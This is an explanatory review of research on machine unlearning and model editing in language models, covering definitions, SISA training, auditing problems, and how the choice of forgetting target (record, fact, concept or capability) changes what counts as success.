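# Reviews of machine unlearning and model editing for language model safety

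## What unlearning, editing and the reviews of them are

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model, or the system around it, so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen target, such as a person's phone number, the text of a novel or a recipe for a toxin. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a model's answer about one chosen fact and leaves the rest alone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the policy interest in unlearning to about 2016, when experts began to propose it as a way for companies to honour the right to erasure in European privacy law. Researchers have since extended unlearning to copyright and to hazardous knowledge, which could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

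### How a language model learns a fact

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, when the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better next time.

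A language model is trained to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, which is the average of −log p(y | x), where x is the text so far and y is the text that actually follows. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The training algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the better direction. When the probability of "Paris" reaches 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

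Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Most unlearning methods for language models are a form of fine-tuning, and so is relearning, in which someone trains the lost knowledge back in.

Training does not store each fact in its own separate set of weights. Each passage slightly changes a great many weights, and the next passage changes many of the same ones, so the weights that help produce "Paris" are also used for other cities, other questions and French grammar. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that changing one piece of knowledge can disturb unrelated ones.

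In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a minimal set of layers that still led to "German" when the other layers were given data about someone else, such as Bill Gates. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the answer needed about six processing steps on average. In roughly 80% of cases, they also found a second, deeper route to the same answer. They leave open whether the model uses these backup routes in ordinary operation. Even so, damaging only the main route may leave the fact retrievable.

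A model's ability to recall a fact can also depend on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked when each fact became available during a model's training in six question formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept one copy of each fact, a fact available in one format should have been available in every other format the model could already handle. In 47.9% of the testable cases it was not. They then searched other models for small groups of components that served one fact in one format. In a representative test on countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Unlearning or editing a fact using only one kind of question may therefore leave it intact in the model's answers to other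 kinds.

Knowledge is not spread evenly over the whole network. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons that strongly affect recall of facts about one well-known person or place, though not for every name they tested. When they reversed the signal of the "Obama" neuron in the model Qwen2.5-7B, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump hardly changed. The effect held for 131 of 200 popular names in that model and was weaker in the six other models tested. Yona and colleagues treat these neurons as access points to the facts. Reversing a neuron's signal is a convenient way to control recall, but it does not delete the facts, which return when the signal is restored.

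Each record in a database has an address, so an administrator can find it, delete it and confirm that it is gone. Bogen and colleagues point out that training data can work like this, but a model's weights cannot. The clean way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, at full cost.

### A phone number and a prime minister

Suppose a woman discovers that a chatbot gives out her private phone number when prompted with her name and street, and she asks the developer to remove it. The developer gathers the training texts that contain the number, which are called the forget set. The remaining training data, or in practice a sample of it, is called the retain set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning strictly: the altered model should be approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain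 set alone.

Hardly anyone can afford to train that comparison model at full scale, so developers work on the existing weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the aim of most such methods as keeping one sum low:

λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f is a forgetting term, low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, which rises if the model gets worse at everything else. Ω grows as the weights move away from their original values. The three multipliers set the weight of each term, and the one on L_f needs to be large enough to remove the number but small enough not to ruin the model.

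The forget set is the weak point because it only approximates what the woman wants removed. Xu and colleagues note that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the knowledge. For example, there may be a copy of the number in a forum post that nobody found. Even a complete forget set doesn't guarantee that the model won't output the number. Bogen and colleagues explain that a model retrained without a given phone number has still learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like, and may generate that one anyway.

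Developers also have to decide what the model should answer instead. No correct replacement exists for the phone number. They may settle for a refusal, an irrelevant reply or whatever a retrained model would have produced. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented author. Before unlearning, the model supplied the author's name. Afterwards it replied that the name "is not mentioned", followed by a nonsense word. Whether that counts as success depends on which kind of answer the developers wanted.

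Model editing changes particular facts that a model has learned. For example, a country may have a new prime minister while a model trained last year still names the old one. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit as a change of object, written (s, r, o → o*). Here s is the country's prime minister, r is "is", o is the old name and o* is the new one. Besides the new answer, they judge an edit by its generality and locality. Generality means that answers to related questions also change, so a user who asks for the head of government gets the new name too. Locality means that unrelated answers, such as the names of other countries' leaders, stay the same.

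Unlearning and editing are thus both bounded changes, and in both the boundary is hard to draw. Liu and colleagues borrow their notion of unlearning scope directly from editing research. An edit comes with a new answer, which anyone can check by asking the model. Unlearning often has no new answer, and it is much harder to show that the old answer is gone than to show that a new one is present. Xu and colleagues accept a successful edit as evidence of removal only as far as somebody has tested for what remains of the old fact.

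Reviewers disagree about how closely unlearning and model editing are related. Wang and colleagues regard unlearning as unsuitable for updating facts because it targets particular training examples. Ren and colleagues list one form of model editing among the methods that aim at real removal. Yoon and colleagues put editing outside unlearning because it overwrites an answer without removing the influence of the forget set. The same method may therefore be called unlearning in one review and editing in another.

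### Why it matters who holds the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline. Users of a closed-weight model reach it only through the developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a faulty version.

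Releasing the weights ends that control. A developer can release a closed model later but cannot undo the release, and anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune a copy, remove its safeguards and share the result. This is already a danger because advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

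How thorough unlearning must be depends on who has access to the weights. For a chatbot behind a company's service, it may be enough that the model doesn't output a phone number it still stores, because the company controls what reaches the user. Someone who has downloaded the weights can probe and retrain them without limit, so any knowledge still stored there is protected only by the difficulty of extracting it.

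### The kinds of review

The literature on both fields is large, and reviews come in several forms that call for different kinds of reading.

A survey collects the papers on a topic and sorts them. Shankar and colleagues searched four databases for papers from 2023 to 2026 that paired "large language model" with "unlearn", screened the results by hand and kept only those in English. They included preprints, which surveys in this field must do to be current, so some of the evidence has not passed peer review. Searching for "unlearn" can also miss work that has the same aim but uses another name for it.

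A systematization of knowledge (SoK), a format from computer security, reorganises existing work under a new scheme that is expected to show something the old one hid. Ren and colleagues' SoK sorts unlearning methods by what their designers intended, whereas earlier surveys sorted them by technique.

A position paper defends a single claim and uses the literature as evidence. Yoon and colleagues, for example, argue that researchers misapply the word "unlearning" to many things, including refusals and lowered test scores. An open-problems paper lists what researchers cannot yet do and proposes an agenda. Many surveys end with a short version of such a paper. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), for instance, closes with unsolved problems, including how to guarantee forgetting and how to choose what to erase, and calls current solutions immature.

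How much an omission matters depends on the form of the review. A general survey of methods is incomplete if it leaves out failed attempts at removal, but a position paper on terminology may leave them out because they are irrelevant to its point.

The reviews have appeared in five overlapping waves. The years below are when each review first came out, and journal versions can have later dates. For example, Xu and colleagues list the survey by Liu and colleagues under 2025, though it came out in February 2024.

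- From 2022: surveys of unlearning as a privacy technique, mostly for models other than language models. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an early one.
- From 2023: surveys of editing, among them the one by Wang and colleagues in October.
- From late 2023: surveys of unlearning in language models, first by Si and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, then at greater length by Liu and colleagues.
- From late 2024: critical papers, with Bogen and colleagues in December 2024 and Yoon and colleagues in 2026.
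- In 2026: surveys of security and of AI agents, which are models that use tools and stored memory to carry out tasks. Shankar and colleagues published theirs in July and Xu and colleagues theirs in September.

Readers can ask whether a review distinguishes removal, where the target's influence is no longer in the weights, from suppression, where the model only stops expressing it in ordinary use. Shankar and colleagues consider it unresolved whether current methods achieve removal or suppression, so a review that uses one word for both obscures an open problem. Readers can also ask whether the review openly reports that people have recovered supposedly removed knowledge from models. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of recovery tests affects the results that studies report, so readers can't judge a success rate if the review doesn't mention those tests.

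## Unlearning as removing the influence of a person's data

The early surveys of unlearning were motivated by privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024) lists similar laws in California and Japan and a proposed one in Canada. Two surveys titled *Machine Unlearning*, one by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) and the other by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), interpret the law as also requiring companies to delete the data's influence from their trained models, but neither gives a legal argument for this interpretation. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah, 2025) cites Article 17 only as motivation and leaves open whether any technical operation would satisfy it.

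The privacy-era surveys share a standard of success that came from this reading of the law. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the company's model from one retrained without the person's records.

### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Training is partly random. The algorithm takes its examples in small batches, in an order that changes from run to run, and parallel hardware adds further variation. Two runs on identical data therefore end in different weights, and a mismatch with one particular retrained model proves nothing. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compared distributions instead. Imagine training a model on everyone's records and then unlearning one woman's, thousands of times over, and noting how often each possible model comes out. Then imagine training thousands of models that never saw her records. Unlearning is exact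 if both collections have the same distribution, that is, if for every set S of possible models

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = P[A(D∖F) ∈ S]

Here D is the training data, F is the forget set, A is the training algorithm and U is the unlearning procedure.

Approximate unlearning relaxes this equality. Its certified form limits the difference, using an inequality from differential privacy, a standard that bounds how much one person's data can change the result of a computation:

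P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. ε limits their ratio, and δ allows a small extra gap. Suppose S contains every model that outputs the woman's phone number, and 1% of the models retrained without her records would output it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most about 1.2% of the unlearned models may output it. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning.

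The best-known certified method comes from Guo and colleagues. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would differ if the record had been absent, then changes them to match in a single update. The estimate is slightly off, so the developer adds random noise to the loss during training to hide the remaining error. This works for linear models, whose loss has one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that the estimate can become unstable there. Li and colleagues conclude that the guarantee does not extend to such models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) also mentions guarantees that hold only in low-dimensional settings, which are far from that of a model with billions of weights. Abdullah reports that Koloskova and colleagues (2025) and others have more recently extended formal guarantees to neural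 networks under different assumptions.

Researchers disagree about whether any ε above zero is good enough. Bourtoule and colleagues require a deleted record to contribute nothing. Differential privacy could guarantee that only at ε = 0, and a model trained under that condition could not learn anything. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe work by Sekhari and colleagues showing that a model trained with differential privacy has automatically unlearned any group of records up to the size its guarantee covers. A company that accepts this definition of unlearning could answer a deletion request without changing the model.

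Surveys also apply the word "exact" loosely. In amnesiac unlearning, the developer stores the weight changes caused by each batch and later subtracts the changes that came from batches containing the deleted record. Wang, Tian and colleagues list this method as exact, while Li and colleagues list it as approximate. "Approximate" fits the definition better, because every later batch started from weights that the record had already altered, and subtraction does not undo that. The two surveys disagree in the same way about DeltaGrad, which approximates retraining from stored intermediate results.

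### How SISA makes retraining cheaper

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with introducing machine unlearning. Their method suits models that amount to a few sums over the training data. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how often each word occurs in spam, so its owner can delete an email by subtracting that email's counts. Neural networks contain no such sums. For these, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA training, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

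1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. A separate model, called a constituent, trains on each shard in isolation, so a record can influence only one constituent.
3. The developer cuts each shard into slices. The constituent trains on the first slice, then on the first and second together, and so on, and the developer saves its weights before adding each new slice.
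4. All the constituents respond to every query, and a majority vote or an average of their predictions gives the final answer.

When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the slice that contains the record, restores the weights saved just before training on that slice, and retrains only the affected constituent model from there. The other constituent models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

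If a developer splits a million records into 10 equal shards, deleting one record requires retraining a single constituent on 100,000 records, whereas full retraining covers a million on each pass. The deletion therefore repeats at most a tenth of the ensemble's training. Slicing can reduce this further. With five slices per shard, the constituent trains on 20,000 records, then 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000, or 300,000 in all. If the deleted record is in the last slice, the developer repeats only the final stage, which is a third of that constituent's training and a thirtieth of the ensemble's. If it is in the first slice, the developer retrains the constituent from scratch. The average over the five slices is about 73% of one constituent's training, or 7% of the ensemble's.

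Sharding saves less time as deletion requests accumulate. If ten people request deletion at once and their records are spread randomly across ten shards, the developer has to retrain six or seven of the ten constituent models on average. Thirty requests affect nearly all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

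In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from Purchase, a set of shopping records, 4.63 times faster than full retraining. It handled 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories of photograph, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy (whether the right category was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each constituent was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting the constituents from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points, but all the constituents then share that starting model, and SISA offers no fast way to delete anything from it.

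These results make SISA a poor fit for pre-training language models. With ten constituent models, each would learn from a tenth of the text, and every answer would require running all ten. The developer would also have to keep many saved copies of the weights and the entire training set, including the data of people who may later ask for deletion.

### Cases the definition handles badly

Unlearning is defined in terms of records, but people usually care about whether a model reveals facts about them. If a company deletes everything a person gave it, but their phone number also appears in a neighbour's message, unlearning can meet the definition even though the chatbot still gives out the number.

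*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a related puzzle with a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. Two friends lent identical bricks, and one asks for theirs back. That brick is in the castle, but the other friend's is unused. The paper asks whether the builder may return the unused brick and leave the castle alone. If so, a company holding two identical records could delete one and leave the model unchanged.

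Researchers studying social networks face a similar difficulty, because deleting a user may mean deleting the user's own details, their links to other users, or both. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe methods for each, which all still require someone to specify which data the request covers.

A retrained model can also predict the deleted fact. Suppose a hospital deletes a patient's file and retrains its model from scratch without it. The model may still predict from his prescriptions that he has diabetes, because it learned the connection from thousands of other patients' data. This counts as a success under the retraining standard. *High-Dimensional Statistics* sets a stricter criterion, under which no information about the deleted data should be recoverable from the model. Taken literally, this criterion is impossible for a useful model to meet when the deleted fact follows from patterns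 in other people's data.

Even a model that fully meets this standard can expose the deleted data to someone who kept the old model and compares the two. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues could infer whether a given record had been deleted by comparing a model's outputs before and after unlearning. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted particular sentences by comparing two versions of a language model. If the old model's weights were open, anyone may have a copy.

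### Why the weights cannot prove it

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that the company is honest. Thudi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SISA, considered a dishonest company that wants to keep its model unchanged but convince an auditor that it retrained without a certain record. As evidence, the company offers a training log that lists the weights at each step and the batch of data used to compute the next weights. The auditor repeats the steps and checks that the weights match.

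The company can forge this log. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from the examples in its batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. For each step that used the record, the company searches for a batch without that record that produces nearly the same change. It then replaces the original batch in the log without changing any weights.

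Larger batches make forgery easier because averages over more examples vary less. If the update from a single example has variance σ², then the average update over a batch of b examples has a probability of at most σ²/(bε²) of lying a distance ε or more from its expected value, where ε is measured between sets of weights. Doubling the batch size therefore halves the bound. Thudi and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of training steps and any tolerance above zero, the probability of successful forgery approaches 1 as batches grow.

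They then tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For randomly chosen steps that had used a particular image, they drew batches from the other images and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step missed those weights by about 0.000001. When they drew only from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001. They forged individual steps of one small model, and accept that a stricter check might catch this particular forgery. But the company already has the genuine log, so it only needs to replace the steps that used the record.

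Thudi and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined when it is tested by how close a model's weights are to those of a retrained model, because the original model may pass unchanged. They want unlearning to be defined by the procedure the company carried out, with outside auditors confirming that procedure. Their argument is strong as a point about evidence, because a company that honestly retrains has removed the record's influence but cannot show this by handing over the weights. The distributional definition has the same practical problem, because an auditor who receives one model cannot see the distribution it came from.

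*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable. It proposes replacing them with a statistical test of independence on the model's outputs, which needs no retrained model for comparison. An auditor could run such a test to check how the model behaves, but not to establish what the company did.

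### What the surveys cover

The privacy-era surveys differ most in how they treat verification. Nguyen and colleagues' broad 2022 survey concentrated on formulations and definitions but added verification to the general framework, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) made verification part of the definition by defining an unlearning algorithm as an update procedure and a certificate. It treats experimental results alone as insufficient for privacy-sensitive uses.

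Li and colleagues distinguish verification, in which people check a company's claim, from evaluation, in which the company checks its own work. In one verification method, a person hides a trigger in her data before sharing it. If the model still reacts to the trigger after the supposed deletion, her data probably still influences it. The method can't help people who shared their data without a trigger. Li and colleagues compare their survey with ten earlier ones and credit none of them with covering language models, verification metrics or the debate over approximate unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys verification specifically, and argues that it is needed because companies offering unlearning may not be honest.

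Both of the larger 2024 surveys divide methods into exact and approximate. Li and colleagues then sort the approximate methods by whether they manipulate the data or the model, while Wang, Tian and colleagues sort by mathematical technique. Li and colleagues name sensitive information left in the weights as the drawback of approximate methods.

Language models get little attention in most of this work. The methods in Li and colleagues' main summary apply to regression models, image classifiers, graph networks and similar systems. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that most unlearning studies use image datasets, and the only two text datasets they list are for classifying documents. They give language models one subsection, in a version of the survey that cites work from 2025. There they distinguish methods that change the model's weights from methods they call suppression-based, which control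 the output and leave the weights unchanged. But they also describe the first group as updating weights "to suppress targeted information", so their wording does not distinguish removal from suppression. They report that image generators have regained supposedly erased concepts after harmless fine-tuning. In the subsection on language models, they call for tests against attacks but report no comparable finding.

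### Exact deletion in language models

Research on language models has kept a model retrained without the person's data as an ideal, but mostly without guarantees that unlearning matches it. Some recent work tries to restore those guarantees.

Abdullah describes several methods that apply the isolation in SISA to small additions instead of whole models. S3T (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) confines data to separate add-on components, and LMEraser (Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns private data to separately tuned prompts. Muresanu and colleagues (2025) replace fine-tuning with examples placed in the model's input, which a developer can remove. These methods make exact deletion practical for the data used to adapt a model, but not for what the underlying model learned in pre-training.

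Abdullah's own method replays the training. The developer has to prepare for this by logging the examples in each batch, the random seed and the learning rate, and by saving the weights from time to time. To delete an example, the developer returns to the last state saved before the model first trained on it and runs the rest of the training again. A dummy with zero weight takes the example's place, so the rest of the training keeps its original order.

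Abdullah tested the replay on Pythia 2.8B by deleting a random 5% of the training examples. All 2,775,208,960 values in the resulting model matched, bit for bit, those from a separate reference run with the same examples blanked out, and the state of the training algorithm matched too. A test on Llama 3.2 1B, with 400 of 4,000 examples deleted, gave the same result. The replay and the reference run shared most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake common to both.

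The experiments also show that "the model retrained without the data" can refer to more than one result. In a smaller model, Abdullah compared the replay with two alternatives, dropping the deleted examples from their batches and repacking the remaining examples into new batches. All three methods used the same remaining data, but both alternatives produced different weights from the replay. A developer who promises a bit-for-bit match therefore has to specify which training run the model should match. Matching one specified run is also a narrower achievement than matching the distribution of all ordinary retraining runs.

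Replay saves little time when the deleted examples are scattered. In a single pass through the data, the earliest of m randomly placed examples tends to come about 1/(m + 1) of the way in, and the developer has to repeat everything from that point on, or about m/(m + 1) of the training. This share is half for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. For Pythia 2.8B, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

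Both tests started from models that other developers had already trained, and covered only the further training that Abdullah had logged. The method could not remove a phone number that a model had learned during its original pre-training. Abdullah acknowledges that a dishonest operator who controls both the files and the fingerprints used to check them could forge the records. The log also lists the identifiers of deleted examples, which could breach a deletion policy if those identifiers point to a person.

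Abdullah also measured how the Llama model responded to questions about the deleted examples, which describe invented authors. The scores had almost the same distribution before and after deletion. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.015, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A developer can therefore remove examples exactly, by a stated definition, and see almost no difference in the answers. The result doesn't show that exact deletion fails to change behaviour, because nobody had measured how much the model had learned about those authors.

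## Records, facts, concepts and capabilities as targets of unlearning

The privacy-era definition covers one kind of target, a set of training records. Reviews of language models also use "unlearning" for the removal of single facts, whole subjects and abilities. A developer who reports that unlearning succeeded may therefore mean any of four results:

| Target | Example | What counts as success |
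|---|---|---|
| Record | One document in the training data | The document no longer influences the weights |
| Fact | One statement, from whatever source | The model cannot state it in any wording |
| Concept | Everything about Harry Potter | The model cannot produce or discuss anything that belongs to the subject |
| Capability | Planning an attack | The model cannot do the task, however the user asks |

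Reviews group these targets in different ways. Bogen and colleagues divide them into observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts. Observed information is a model's training data, and latent information is what the model can derive from it. For example, a model trained on the statements that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia could conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia. Higher-order concepts are more complex combinations of information, including subjects such as basketball and abilities such as mathematical reasoning. Bogen and colleagues concede that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

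### One paper about a pathogen

Suppose a developer trained a model on a paper that reports a finding about how a pathogen spreads, and now considers the finding dangerous.

The developer could treat the paper as a record, delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This removes the paper's influence completely, but review articles and news stories may report the same finding. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a memorization score that helps explain the problem. The score is the probability that a model gives the right output for an example after training on it, minus the probability after training on everything else. If models trained with the paper state the finding correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 80% of the time, the score is 0.1. Deleting the record removes only that difference, so the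 retrained model still states the finding correctly 80% of the time. The unlearning counts as a success because the target was the record, and the record's influence is gone.

To remove the fact, the developer has to stop the model from stating the finding in any wording or language, including in answers to questions that require several steps of reasoning. Even if this succeeded completely, the model would retain some of the paper's influence, because it also learned terminology, methods and other results from it. The model would also retain the concept, so it could still describe the pathogen's biology and close relatives, and a user might work out the finding from those.

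Removing the concept means removing everything about the pathogen, including what doctors need to know about symptoms and vaccines. The model would still have general skills learned from the rest of biology, such as planning experiments and explaining why they fail. A user could paste the paper into the prompt and ask the model to apply those skills to it. Bogen and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues, who call this return of knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning".

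The capability is gone only if the model gives no useful help in causing harm with the pathogen, whatever the user supplies. Removing every fact may not be necessary, since a model that can state the finding may be unable to plan anything with it. It also may not be enough, because a model may rebuild a capability from harmless knowledge. Success is also harder to measure. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues point out that it measures answers about hazardous knowledge rather than harmful action, so a low score is only indirect evidence that a capability is gone.

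Unlearning specific records can leave behind a capability learned from them in harmless subjects as well. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on worked solutions to maths problems. After unlearning, the model fails the questions in that dataset but still solves many other difficult problems. Whether the unlearning worked depends on whether a model retrained without the dataset could also solve those other problems. If it could not, the unlearned model still has a skill it gained from the dataset.

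### The account by Liu and colleagues

In a 2025 survey in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Liu and colleagues aimed to extend unlearning beyond privacy to unwanted capabilities. They define the task as removing the influence of chosen targets and the associated capabilities, efficiently and without harming performance on anything else. A target can be particular data points or higher-level knowledge that the developer describes with a prompt or a concept.

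This definition joins two aims, removing the influence of data and removing capabilities. Liu and colleagues consider the first often crucial for intellectual property and the second more practical for safety. They call the aims intertwined but use them to sort the applications of unlearning. Copyright and privacy fall under data influence, while toxic text, bias, false statements and instructions for weapons fall under capabilities. Unlearning might offer a milder remedy in privacy cases such as that of WW International, where the US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of the company's weight-loss app because its model contained children's health information that the company had no right to use.

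A single project can shift from targeting records to targeting a concept. Liu and colleagues describe how Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. A copyright complaint would concern the books, which are records. But the goal was a model that produced no Harry Potter content, even content it had learned from blog posts or news articles, so the target was a concept.

Liu and colleagues also say that the forget set can be a sample of the training data, text extracted from the model or new text written to represent the target. This is practical because developers often cannot trace every source of a piece of knowledge, and the examples usually stand for something more general. However, the retraining standard does not work for a forget set that was never in the training data. If experts write 1,000 new questions and answers about the pathogen to serve as the forget set,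 retraining without them changes nothing, so the original model already counts as perfectly unlearned. Developers who use such a forget set need another test of success.

The survey's general formula balances forgetting against retention, much like Xu and colleagues' formula, but it also includes the answer the developer wants after unlearning. This answer can be a substitute, as when Eldan and Russinovich replaced "Quidditch", the sport in the Harry Potter books, with "Skyball". Liu and colleagues warn that substitutes blur the line between legitimate answers and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The answer can also be a refusal, but the model may then refuse questions outside the target too. Some methods specify no new answer and only push the model away from its old one.

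Liu and colleagues tabulate 22 earlier studies with their targets. Only four aim for responses close to those of a retrained model, and Liu and colleagues mark this aim as impossible to evaluate on large language models in all four cases because retraining them is impractical. Many of the other studies aim to change the output, for example to an irrelevant answer, a refusal or less toxic text.

The survey recommends judging success by comparing the model with a retrained one, asking difficult questions within the target's scope, and running attacks that detect whether a text was in the training data. The comparison and the attacks suit records, and the difficult questions suit facts and concepts. Liu and colleagues do not match tests to targets in this way, so a developer could pass a test meant for one target and claim success on another.

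### How other reviews choose the target

Liu and colleagues contrast their survey with an earlier one that focuses on privacy, *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023). The earlier survey starts from a person's legal rights, so its target is that person's data, either in stored chats or in the model, and not dangerous capabilities. It compares language models with search engines, where a company can drop a link from its index, or the link stops working once the source page is gone. Neither remedy works on a trained model.

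Even personal data does not always correspond to a training record. In a revised version of the review, Zhang and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT twice about a dead professor of medicinal chemistry and getting two different accounts, both with errors, including in the date of death. They interpret the GDPR as giving people rights over such inaccurate data too, but an invented date may have no training record for a developer to delete.

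Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, distinguish exact text from acquired knowledge, such as facts and insights. They note that some knowledge, such as Newton's laws of motion, has "interwoven lineages". Deleting one physics textbook would hardly affect what a model can say about those laws.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers and divides unlearning requests into two levels. Sample-level requests target particular texts, while entity-level requests target a person, a book, a bias or a capability. Developers usually turn an entity-level request into a set of sample texts, called the forget set. Qiu and colleagues define the goal as a model that no longer memorizes the content of the forget set and preserves everything else. This definition suits a book better than a capability, because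 a model could lose every sample text about planning an attack and still be able to plan one. They acknowledge that what the forget set should contain is still an open question.

Xu and colleagues distinguish the targets more sharply. They observe that a fact or capability may come from unknown records, so a request to remove it needs its own explicit target and standard of comparison. One of their examples is ToolDelete, a method by Cheng and Amiri that removes a model's ability to use chosen software tools. Cheng and Amiri tested it on a model with 7 billion weights, removing its ability to use 20% of its tools. The score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while the score for the remaining tools went from 73.1 to 73.3. Tools are an unusually clear target because a developer can list them and test each one, whereas nobody can write a similar list for a capability such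 as planning an attack.

Two papers from 2026 try to settle the terminology but define "unlearning" differently. Yoon and colleagues reserve the term for the removal of records. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a concept or behaviour. By their definitions, untraining should match a model retrained without the forget set, while unlearning should match one retrained without any of the training examples that show the behaviour.

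Their illustration uses a dataset of shapes, with a forget set of one star and two circles. A model retrained without these three still recognizes circles, because many others remain in the data, but it no longer recognizes the star. This is the correct result for untraining, whereas unlearning should make the model fail on all circles and stars. One paper therefore treats removing dangerous biology as a central case of unlearning, while the other doesn't count it as unlearning.

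### Scope and entanglement

Liu and colleagues call the boundary of a target its "scope". After unlearning, the target should no longer appear in responses to prompts inside the scope, and the model should answer other prompts as before. The difficult cases lie near the boundary. A translated question about the forgotten fact is inside the scope, but Liu and colleagues report that unlearning with English examples alone does not guarantee the same result in other languages. A question about econometrics may be outside the scope when the target is economics, even though the two subjects share much of their content.

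This closeness between what should be removed and what should be kept is called entanglement. Part of it is logical. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris can infer the forgotten fact from that statement.

Removing a fact can therefore mean removing other facts that nobody objected to. If a model must forget that Ann is Ben's aunt, it should not retain both that Ann is Carol's sister and that Carol is Ben's mother, because together they imply it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes searching for such chains and removing the set of facts that breaks every chain found with the least loss. In this example, removing either supporting fact would break the chain, but the model would lose a harmless truth. The search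 also has to find every chain, including those that pass through people the request does not mention.

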